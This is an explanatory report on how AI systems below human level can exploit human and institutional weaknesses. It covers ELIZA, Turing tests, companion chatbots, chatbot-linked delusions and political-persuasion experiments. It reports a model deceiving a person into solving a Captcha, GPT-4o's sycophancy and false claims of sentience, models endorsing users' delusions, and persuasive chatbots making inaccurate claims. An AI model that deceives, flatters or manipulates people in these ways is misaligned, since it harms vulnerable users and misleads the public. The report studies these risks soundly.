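# Risks from AI systems below human-level ability that exploit human cognitive and institutional weaknesses

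## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Most writing about catastrophic danger from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns machines that equal or surpass people at nearly everything, such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "superintelligence". A smaller literature concerns machines that fall well short of that. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that one of its language models had tricked a person into solving a Captcha for it, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that such a model could "create all kinds of mayhem" in criminal hands, although he thought it had little to do with general intelligence.

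The claim is that AI systems below human-level ability (clearly worse than a competent adult across most intellectual tasks taken together) can do serious and perhaps catastrophic harm by exploiting weaknesses in people and institutions. People grow attached to things that answer them, and they stop checking a machine that is usually right. Institutions assume that a long, well-written letter took somebody an afternoon to write.

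Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, put an early version of the argument to a US Senate committee in 2019. He said that people had worried about the day when technology would overwhelm human strengths and take their jobs, and so had "missed this earlier point when technology hacks human weaknesses". He had learned the principle as a child magician. A magician can fool an astrophysicist without knowing any astrophysics, so long as he knows the astrophysicist's weaknesses. Harris's examples were the systems that choose the next video on YouTube or the next post on Facebook, which are clearly not general intelligences. He also pointed out that a company can gain influence over behaviour by making people more predictable, without improving the machine. Harris, who was campaigning for regulation, was arguing that technology can exploit human weaknesses before it can overwhelm human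 strengths. Most of the dispute is about a separate question, which is how much harm a system can do once it can exploit those weaknesses.

The claim is also narrower than the observation that an AI need not be general to be dangerous. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives the obvious example of a model with strong biological knowledge that helps an expert develop a weapon. Such cases fall outside the claim because the danger comes from the pathogen, and the model does not need to deceive anyone or lull anyone into complacency.

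### The systems, the routes to harm and the grades of harm

The word "AI" covers everything from a benefits calculator to an agent that can prove theorems, and evidence about one kind of system is often of little use for judging another. Four classes are enough to distinguish them.

| Class | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based software | A program that follows rules written by people and learns nothing | A calculator that works out what a benefit claimant owes |
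| Narrow learned system | A system that has learned from data to do one kind of task | The ranking of videos on YouTube |
| General language model | A model that has learned from text and can converse and write on most subjects; mainly the small or older ones matter here | GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023 |
| Frontier agent | One of the strongest current models, acting through software tools over many steps | Claude Fable 5.2, released by the company Anthropic in November 2026 |

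A system can beat every human at one task and still be below human-level ability. A debt calculator does arithmetic faster than any clerk but can do nothing else.

Harm can arise in three ways. In directed exploitation, a person uses an AI system to exploit other people's weaknesses, as when a romance scammer has a chatbot write his love letters. In learned exploitation, a system comes to exploit people because its training or its task rewards it for doing so, though nobody asked for this. For example, a chatbot scored on whether users approve of its answers may learn to flatter them. Unaimed harm occurs when people or institutions fail to catch a system's errors, as when a risk score wrongly marks a family as fraudulent and a busy caseworker signs the form.

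Learned exploitation is the least familiar of these. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a version of it in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He said that most thinkers on AI safety fear either bad people using AI or an AI that seizes power on purpose, but that he found another possibility scarier. If the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from the world, it might "subtly" convince everybody of something without anyone intending it. A smaller case may already have happened. OpenAI's GPT-4o became known for extreme sycophancy, agreeing with users and praising them whatever they wrote. According to Transformer, this behaviour "may have played a significant role" in several suicides. The cautious wording is appropriate, since a suicide seldom has a single cause.

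Serious harm means that many people lose their livelihoods or their lives. For example, an agency bills thousands of families for debts they do not owe, and some lose their homes. Catastrophic harm reaches a large share of humanity, as would a nuclear war that began because officers trusted a false alarm. Existential harm is extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance under a world dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. The ordinary version of the claim concerns serious harm, and the strong version concerns catastrophic harm.

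### Why the question remains live in December 2026

This subject may seem out of date, because frontier agents now beat experts in some fields, most plainly in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls them superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

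The same class of system does less well at ordinary office work. The research institute Epoch AI gave leading models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning a research project, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Their successors came out in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither they nor the four other models tested met the employee standard. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, if AGI means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But when Mollick asked it to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught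 in 1941, its first version was accurate and joyless, and it did not identify the problem until he complained.

It is hard to say whether a frontier agent is more or less capable than a competent adult. A swindle by such an agent in 2026 is therefore poor evidence for the claim, which is about systems below human level.

Weaker models are still widely used. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models, which anyone may copy and run. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) made up about 75% of the downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion made up 33.8%. Many of these models fit on a good personal computer. Researchers also favour small models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, a survey from November 2026, found that the open models used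 in the scientific papers it covered had a median size of 8 billion parameters. Much of the published evidence about language models therefore concerns fairly weak ones, which is an advantage for a report on systems below human-level ability.

Downloads are a loose measure of use. Lambert and Brand warn that automated software tests download small models repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts as one download. Download counts also differ from usage figures on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models. In January 2026, models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose popular models are very large, produced 31% of the text that the leading open models generated there. None of these figures cover the simplest systems. Lambert and Brand excluded specialised models such as classifiers, which sort items into categories,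 partly because these can dominate download counts. For narrow learned systems, the scale of the large platforms is a better guide. Harris told the Senate in 2019 that YouTube had 1.9 billion users and that its recommendations drove 70% of its traffic.

Weak systems will probably stay in use because they are cheaper. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already don't justify the cost of Fable 5.2. Writing a million slightly different begging letters, most of which will earn nothing, seems to be such a task.

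### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. People and institutions have some weaknesses that a system with narrow abilities can exploit.
2. Systems below human-level ability have those narrow abilities, and can apply them cheaply and at scale.
3. Existing defences do not correct the harm in time.
4. The harm is serious or, in the strong version, catastrophic.

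All four conditions have to hold for the same systems. An argument shows nothing about weak machines if it uses a gifted confidence trickster as evidence of human weaknesses, a frontier agent as evidence of ability, and a war as evidence of severity.

Premise 1 is more informative when it names a weakness and an ability sufficient to exploit it. If it means only that people can fall for simple tricks, it is close to trivial. To exploit automation complacency, the habit of checking a machine less than its error rate warrants because it usually works, a system needs only to be right most of the time. Exploiting automation bias, which means following a machine's advice over other evidence, takes even less ability, because the system only has to give advice to somebody in the habit of taking it. Political persuasion is harder. In their Conversations with Tyler interview, the economist Tyler Cowen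 told Altman that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and that he worries about AI persuasion less than many of his friends do. Altman replied that he hoped Cowen was right.

Premise 2 is about supply. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, collected reactions to Altman's prediction that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Aiden Buzzetti of the Bull Moose Project was sceptical, answering that chatbots still invented books and articles, and that a persuasive one would be no different from a rhetorically gifted human. This is a reasonable reply to Altman, but it doesn't refute the premise, because a rhetorically gifted human who costs almost nothing and can hold a million conversations at once would be enough. Christopher Alexander of Pioneer Development Group, whom Lee also interviewed,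 expected the gain to come from learning which content works, how often to show it and when. Online advertising already does this with narrow learned systems.

A person can accept both of these premises and still reject the conclusion, because defences may keep up. Kokotajlo did so in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), which he labelled speculation. He considered what would follow if software that could find the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience arrived before AGI. He expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve alongside it, so that collective reasoning would get worse without collapsing. For official decisions, the main defence is human oversight, in which a person is meant to review, correct or stop a system's decisions. The words "in time" in premise 3 matter because a correction can come too late. A bank that reverses a fraudulent transfer the same afternoon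 has corrected the harm, but a court that cancels a false debt after six years has not, at least for a claimant who sold her house to pay it.

The dispute over premise 4 is mostly about its strong version. Marcus holds that how much damage an agent can do depends more on its power, often in the form of access, than on its intelligence. He worries about what he calls "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but widely deployed and connected to the outside world. He remarks that a single idiot with access to the nuclear codes could destroy the world. That is true, but it leaves open who would give a mediocre system such access, and whether anyone would take it away after the first mistakes. Transformer, which is sympathetic to the strong version, concedes that the effects so far are not on a catastrophic scale and that some dangers, including loss of control, do depend on AGI.

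### Borrowed abilities

Two general arguments support the premises about weaknesses and abilities. One is that a system can get people to do what it can't do well itself. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on a web forum, gives the example of a Rubik's Cube. An AI system may be worse than people at physically solving the cube, but this hardly matters if it can pay or persuade someone who is good at it. The Captcha case is another example.

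The system has to recognise that it cannot do something, find a person who can, offer a reason or a payment that the person accepts, and use the result. If it can do all this, it needs only a few social and practical abilities to make up for the many it lacks, such as hands, eyesight, a bank account or a trustworthy face. Much of this is what security specialists call social engineering, which means getting money, access or information by deceiving people rather than by breaking into a machine.

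The short list is still demanding, however, and the essay's conclusion counts against the strong version of the claim. The essay argues that the skill that matters for existential risk is strategic action in the real world: predicting individuals and groups, persuading, delegating, building coalitions, and planning over years while adjusting the plan. It concludes that humanity will not face existential risk from AI before agents reach human level in that skill. Such an agent could be hopeless at many other things, so it need not count as AGI, but it would hardly be a weak system.

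A system's resources also limit what it can do. One reader objected that a small agent on his laptop, with unsuitable goals and not much money, would not get far. The author effectively agreed, replying that strategic ability in the relevant sense depends on the situation and includes the means to act. A system needs money to hire people, and it needs a way to reach them and some credibility to persuade them.

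Weak systems therefore mostly rely on people who are already involved to supply what they lack. In directed exploitation, the swindler supplies the plan, the list of victims and the bank account, and the language model supplies fluent text in a language he may not speak. The model does not have to recognise its own gaps. In cases of unaimed harm, an institution usually supplies what the system lacks. A debt calculator cannot collect a debt, but the agency that runs it can send letters, withhold payments and go to court, and will do so based on the calculator's output unless somebody intervenes. This is Marcus's point about access, and it applies to rule-based software at least as well as to language models.

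### One success in many attempts

The other general argument is that an attacker who needs to fool only one person can succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If each of n people independently has a chance p of falling for a deception, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a fraudulent message has a 1% chance of fooling each of a company's 300 employees. The chance that all 300 resist it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of fooling at least one. With 69 employees, the chance would be about 50%. If the message had only a 0.1% chance of fooling each of the 300 employees, the attacker would still succeed about one time in four.

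These chances are rarely independent. Employees get the same training and the same IT warnings, and they also differ a good deal in how careful they are. In every row of the table, the average chance is 1%, so the attacker can expect three victims per mailing. The rows differ only in how the risk is spread among employees.

| How the 1% average comes about | Chance of fooling at least one of 300 |
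|---|---|
| Everyone has a separate 1% chance | 95% |
| Five careless people have a 60% chance each, and the others none | 99% |
| Half of all messages are good (1.8% per person) and half are poor (0.2%) | 72% |
| One message in ten is good (10% per person) and the others fool nobody | 10% |
| Either everyone falls for the message or nobody does | 1% |

Differences between people help the attacker, because he needs only a few careless employees, but shared circumstances hurt him, because they bunch his successes together in a few lucky mailings, where a second or third victim is of little extra use. He can make up for this by trying again. In the row where one message in ten is good, 30 mailings with fresh messages bring his chance back up to 96%, provided that the staff learn nothing from the earlier ones and nobody blocks him. The formula applied to human swindlers long before there were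 computers. A cheap language model matters to the argument because it lowers the price of trying again with a different message.

The calculation also assumes that deceiving one person is enough. If every payment instead needed approval from two people, and the 300 employees formed 150 fixed pairs, both members of a given pair would fall for the message with a probability of 0.01%, assuming the chances are independent. The chance that the attack succeeds would then drop from 95% to about 1.5%. An institution that lets one person release the money is therefore far easier to rob than its employees' individual judgement would suggest, and the weakness lies more in the institution than in any of its employees.

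The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of harm. A fraudster needs to fool only the most gullible person they can reach, so fraud may succeed even if Cowen is right that people are hard to persuade. Swinging an election requires persuading many voters. When no attacker is involved, a similar calculation applies to errors instead of attempts. A system that decides a million cases and gets 1% of them wrong makes 10,000 wrong decisions, and how many of those ruin someone depends on how many the reviewers catch.

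## Why do people treat simple programs as if they had minds?

The oldest evidence that people have weaknesses simple AI systems could exploit comes from ELIZA, a rule-based program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. ELIZA held typed conversations in English, and people confided in it even though it had no representation of what any sentence meant.

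### How ELIZA produced a reply

Weizenbaum (1966) explained how ELIZA works using the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program finds the keyword "you" and tries the templates for that keyword, one of which matches any sentence with "you" followed somewhere by "me". This template splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reply rule then drops the first part, keeps the third and puts stock words around it, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule works whatever the third part is, so "It seems that you envy me" would produce "What makes you think I envy you".

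When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed an empty remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation. In the exchange that Weizenbaum published, the user mentions that her boyfriend made her come here, talks about her father, and then types "Bullies". The program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. A reader can easily take this for insight, but the program had only stored an earlier phrase and reused it because it had no keyword for "Bullies". *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) confirms that the exchange was real. It describes how researchers got the original code running again after some 60 years, and the code reproduced the conversation except in two places.

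Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a reason. The patient supplies the knowledge the reply lacks, and so keeps feeling that somebody is listening. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot* recounts that people also demanded privacy while they confided in it.

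### Manners towards machines

People can treat a machine as if it had a mind without believing that it has one. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, two communication professors at Stanford, argued in *The Media Equation* that, in the words of Dourish's review, "people treat computers as social actors". In one experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance higher when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as people are more polite about a teacher to the teacher's face. In another, described in The Dish's *Following Our Programming* (2013), participants spent much more time helping a computer match colours to human perception if it had earlier given them useful search results.

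The participants knew that a computer has no feelings to hurt. Nass and Moon, reviewing the experiments in the *Journal of Social Issues*, therefore rejected the explanation that people had mistaken the machines for persons. They attributed the results to overlearned habits that a few social cues can trigger. If they were right, a notice saying "this is only a program" will help less than one might hope. *The Embodied Hijack*, a later survey of research on how people perceive artificial minds, similarly reports that people keep ascribing beliefs and intentions to systems that they agree have none.

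### The Turing test of 2025

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell it from a human in typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, a judge messaged a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to pick the human. Some of the language models received only a short instruction to pass as human, while others also received a persona. The table gives the results over 1,023 games. Blind guessing would give 50%.

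| System | Instructions | Games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Short | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Short | 36% |
| ELIZA (1966) | Its own rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | Short | 21% |

The experiment included ELIZA to check whether the judges were simply credulous, as did the earlier *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). If they were, ELIZA would have fooled them too, but it mostly did not. Even the 23% overstates how many people saw a mind in it, because some judges picked ELIZA as the human for seeming too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI.

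The result shows that a general language model can pass for a stranger in five minutes of small talk. It is much weaker evidence of intelligence, because only 12% of the judges asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. The model was told to play a shy 19-year-old who mostly answers in fewer than five words and does not pretend to know much. This one page of instructions doubled how often judges took GPT-4.5 for the human, so the model passed in good part because the persona hid what it could do. Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, since the machine had to seem more human than an actual person. That is fair, but the actual person was a student or an online worker with nothing at stake. Jones and Bergen suggest longer tests next, and judges who have a reason to care.

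Scammers can use the same ability to pose as human partners. But most people who become attached to chatbots know they are writing to a program. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA in this test, yet it later became the most mourned language model so far.

### Trust, confidences and company

The effect of mistakenly attributing a mind to a program depends on which mental states people attribute to it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked people what mental states they thought a language model had, then let them revise their decisions on its advice. People who thought the model intelligent took its advice more. Those who credited it with feelings and experiences did not, and if anything took it less. Deference therefore seems to depend on apparent competence, and a user can be fond of a chatbot without following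 its advice. Marketing can shift these impressions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that describing models as companions was enough to change the mental capacities people attributed to them, though the effects on reliance were less clear-cut.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attachment by surveying 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and surveying 439 of them again about a year later. The heaviest users at the start later confided more in chatbots and used them more for company. Early confiding did not predict heavier use, which suggests that heavy use leads people to confide rather than the reverse. Heavier users at follow-up also spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others reported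 lower well-being.

The effect is small. By this route, users whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being, and early use had no significant direct link with later well-being. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for initial well-being, but they measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same follow-up survey. Spending less time with others may therefore have led to chatbot use rather than resulted from it. For example, someone may turn to a chatbot because their friends have moved away.

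A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who uses the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either with a companion chatbot or on word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships, though the chatbot users reported more desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises research on companion chatbots, the trial had 183 participants, and four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. The same paper describes an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with guilt appeals or similar tactics, which increased engagement. Finding no harm from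 one chatbot therefore doesn't show that others are harmless.

A trial of this size also cannot detect rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, and about half of the 183 participants used it, the trial would have about a 91% chance of including no such case. The trial is good evidence that chatbots do not make the ordinary user lonelier, but it provides almost no evidence about unusual users.

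Chatbots can also help people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more after using a generative chatbot than people on a waiting list did. This is a lenient comparison, because people on a waiting list get neither attention nor the expectation of getting better. But many people who turn to a chatbot have no therapist, so a waiting list may be their realistic alternative.

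### Delusions

In psychiatry, a delusion is a belief that does not change in response to contrary evidence. Since 2025, doctors, journalists and lawyers have described users whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots, though some of their accounts are better evidence than others.

Individual case reports describe delusions in people who used chatbots, but do not establish what caused them. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He was already in treatment for psychosis when his parents noticed him growing more secretive, and he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting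 factors rather than the primary cause.

A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness in 38 of them. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or for company. These numbers don't show how common either outcome is, because nobody systematically asked patients about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, believes there are far more cases of harm than these 38, but says a causal link is difficult to prove.

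Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages, most of them exchanged with GPT-4o. The chatbot represented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and conversations went on more than 50% longer after such messages than after others. A sympathetic chatbot that never tires and seldom disagrees is bad for someone who believes they have a grand theory of physics. The 19 people came forward because something had gone wrong, so their logs illustrate harmful conversations but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

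The plaintiffs in seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 claim more than the doctors do, alleging that ChatGPT caused dependency, delusions and suicide. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reports that a court has coordinated a number of such cases into a single proceeding in California. Coordinating the cases does not decide whether the allegations are true.

The only figures for a whole user base come from OpenAI, the defendant. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this amounts to 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in the second. Many of these people would have been unwell without ChatGPT. OpenAI also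 warns that detecting such rare conversations produces false alarms. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients have long built delusions around the media available to them, including radio and television, but adds that a chatbot differs in being fluent and responsive. This means a chatbot, unlike a television, can agree with a user's interpretation of the news.

Neither size nor release date reliably predicted how models performed in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which replayed real conversations from 18 of these users to a range of models and had another model score the replies. GPT-4o's replies showed delusional content, such as endorsing the user's false beliefs, 50% of the time, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% for the much newer GPT-5.4. Google's large Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64%, while Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run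 on a good personal computer, scored about 13%. However, Qwen3.5-9B discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5% of the relevant replies. When 350 earlier messages were added to a conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. Feeding a delusion seems to take fluency and agreeableness, which training on users' approval tends to encourage, and fairly weak models have both.

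### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, the default for the previous 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought it back as an option. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. By then, OpenAI (2026) said, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some of those users had begun building their own versions.

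Some of the protest was plainly grief. One user, who had named his or her companion Rui, wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found signs of attachment in about 27% of 1,482 posts from the first nine days, and signs of dependence for work in about 13%. Those posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, tracked the campaign to the end of March 2026 using 61,846 posts by 6,270 authors. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model (a post could count under two headings), 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% mentioned the model's style and the quality of its answers, and 29% mentioned users' rights.

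Any company that discontinues a popular product hears much of this. Customers reasonably complained about lost choice, short notice and disrupted working habits. They may have been wrong about what they had lost, since *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, disputes the claim that the successors had become less empathetic. But customers can also be wrong about how a new recipe differs from the old one, and people don't usually call that a safety problem.

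This case is distinctive because the campaign defended a model with known faults against replacements that had fewer. OpenAI had already rolled back one update of GPT-4o in April 2025 because the update flattered users. OpenAI also reported that clinicians who compared the models' answers to users showing signs of emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Withdrawing a faulty model is one of the simplest corrections a company can make, but some of the people most exposed to the fault may have resisted the withdrawal. In an extreme case, one of the 19 users in the chat-log study came to believe that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible.

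There is no sign that GPT-4o tried to win defenders, but a small minority of users grew attached to it, and their attachment helped keep it available for another 190 days. OpenAI then withdrew the model over their objections and lost little by doing so, since nearly everyone else had stopped using it. A company that earned most of its money from such users would find it much harder to withdraw a model they were attached to.

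## How far can a weak language model change what people believe?

People can be fond of a chatbot without believing what it writes, so attachment is a poor guide to persuasion. The evidence on persuasion is also better than the evidence on attachment, because researchers can measure opinions before and after a conversation and randomly assign who has one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran the largest experiments of this sort. They had 19 language models argue for 707 political positions with adults in the UK. Their total of 76,977 participants includes repeats, and 42,357 different people took part. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to the leading models of early 2025, so the results cover both weak and strong systems.

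### How the experiments measured persuasion

Each participant received a political position at random. One was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how far they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They then exchanged messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and answered the same questions again. They could stop after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

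Answers can drift for reasons unrelated to the model's arguments, so a control group answered the same questions. Most of its members instead chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats or dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final answers. An effect of 9 points means that the average answer was 9 points further along the scale than in the control group, not that 9% of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved 9 points, or one person in ten may have moved 90 while the rest stayed put.

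### How a small model caught up with GPT-4o

The table gives the effects for some of the models. The first two rows come from an earlier experiment in the series, which used only ten of the positions.

| Model | Effect of the ordinary model (points) | Effect with replies chosen for persuasiveness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2 | Not tested |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | 3.1 | Not tested |
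| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.4 | 11.5 |

The smallest model had so little effect that it may have been chance. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, a free model from Meta that runs on a good laptop, had a larger effect of about 6 points. One addition raised that to about 9, roughly the same as the much larger GPT-4o.

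1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from their first experiment, along with each participant's opinion before and after.
2. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so that a conversation of seven turns yielded seven examples, most of them unfinished.
3. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from an unfinished conversation, how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also practised related predictions, such as the participant's next message, so that it would not merely memorise quirks of the data.
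4. In the new experiment, the small model wrote 12 candidate replies to each message from a participant. The trained predictor scored all 12, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Using only the best of 12 drafts improved the small model's results without any change to the model. The large commercial models gained little from this selection, perhaps because their 12 drafts were too similar.

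However, the editor was GPT-4o, which helped the small model at every turn, so the combined system that matched GPT-4o was hardly a weak one. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". This overstates the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the small Llama on some 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised its effect only from 5.9 to 6.7 points, and across the small and large Llamas together, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. A small editor might do nearly as well as GPT-4o, but the experiments did not include one. Training an editor would also require tens of thousands of conversations with opinions attached, and the researchers have kept their raw logs private.

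GPT-3.5 is better evidence that weak models can persuade. It came out more than two years before GPT-4.5, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that it has roughly 20 billion parameters. Without special training or an editor, it moved opinions about as far as GPT-4o did.

The small Llama's starting score may also have been artificially low. To make the open models comparable, the researchers gave them all the same basic training in conversation instead of using the versions that companies release. The one model they tested both ways, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, scored 6.3 points with the researchers' training and 8.7 with its developer's. If the same holds for smaller models, an 8-billion-parameter model as released would persuade better than the table suggests.

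### What else makes a chatbot persuasive

Larger models are more persuasive, but not by much. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. On that trend, matching the 3 points that the small Llama gained from its editor would take an 80-fold increase in computing power.

Conversation helps more, at least at first. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. When the researchers asked some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. But conversation had lost nearly all of its lead by then. In the experiment that followed up both groups, the remaining effect was 3.2 points for the conversation and 3.0 for the written message. These figures have wide margins of error, but they suggest that in the long run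 a chatbot may persuade little better than a good leaflet, which political parties could already print.

Personalisation matters less than many people fear. This fear comes largely from claims that the firm Cambridge Analytica used personal data to sway the 2016 EU referendum and US presidential election. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no more than 1 point in any test. Apparently, mostly the same arguments worked on different people, so tailoring them had little benefit.

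The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. Models given that instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two methods well regarded by political scientists did worse than telling the model only to be persuasive: appealing to the participant's own moral values, and drawing out the participant's views at length before arguing. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

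This fits awkwardly with the idea that AI exploits human weaknesses, because changing one's mind in response to evidence is usually sensible. The weakness is that hardly anyone can check twenty claims in nine minutes. An automated check that agreed well with human fact-checkers rated 81% of the claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies for persuasiveness lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Conversations that combined every persuasive factor moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start, but 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate.

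The falsehoods may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told the large Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. But that instruction lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, so this is a weak test of how persuasive a model could be if it lied much more.

### Have newer models pulled ahead?

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading commercial models of 2025 and compared four of them with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. On whether immigrants living in the US illegally should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, the chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points and the advertisement raised it by 13.5. On raising the minimum wage, the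 chatbots increased opposition by 13.6 points and the advertisement by 5.9. A technical fault kept the minimum-wage advertisement from playing, so its figure comes from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the participants.

Participants spent much longer with a chatbot than with the advertisement, which gave the chatbots an advantage in the comparison. Still, an earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the leading models have probably improved.

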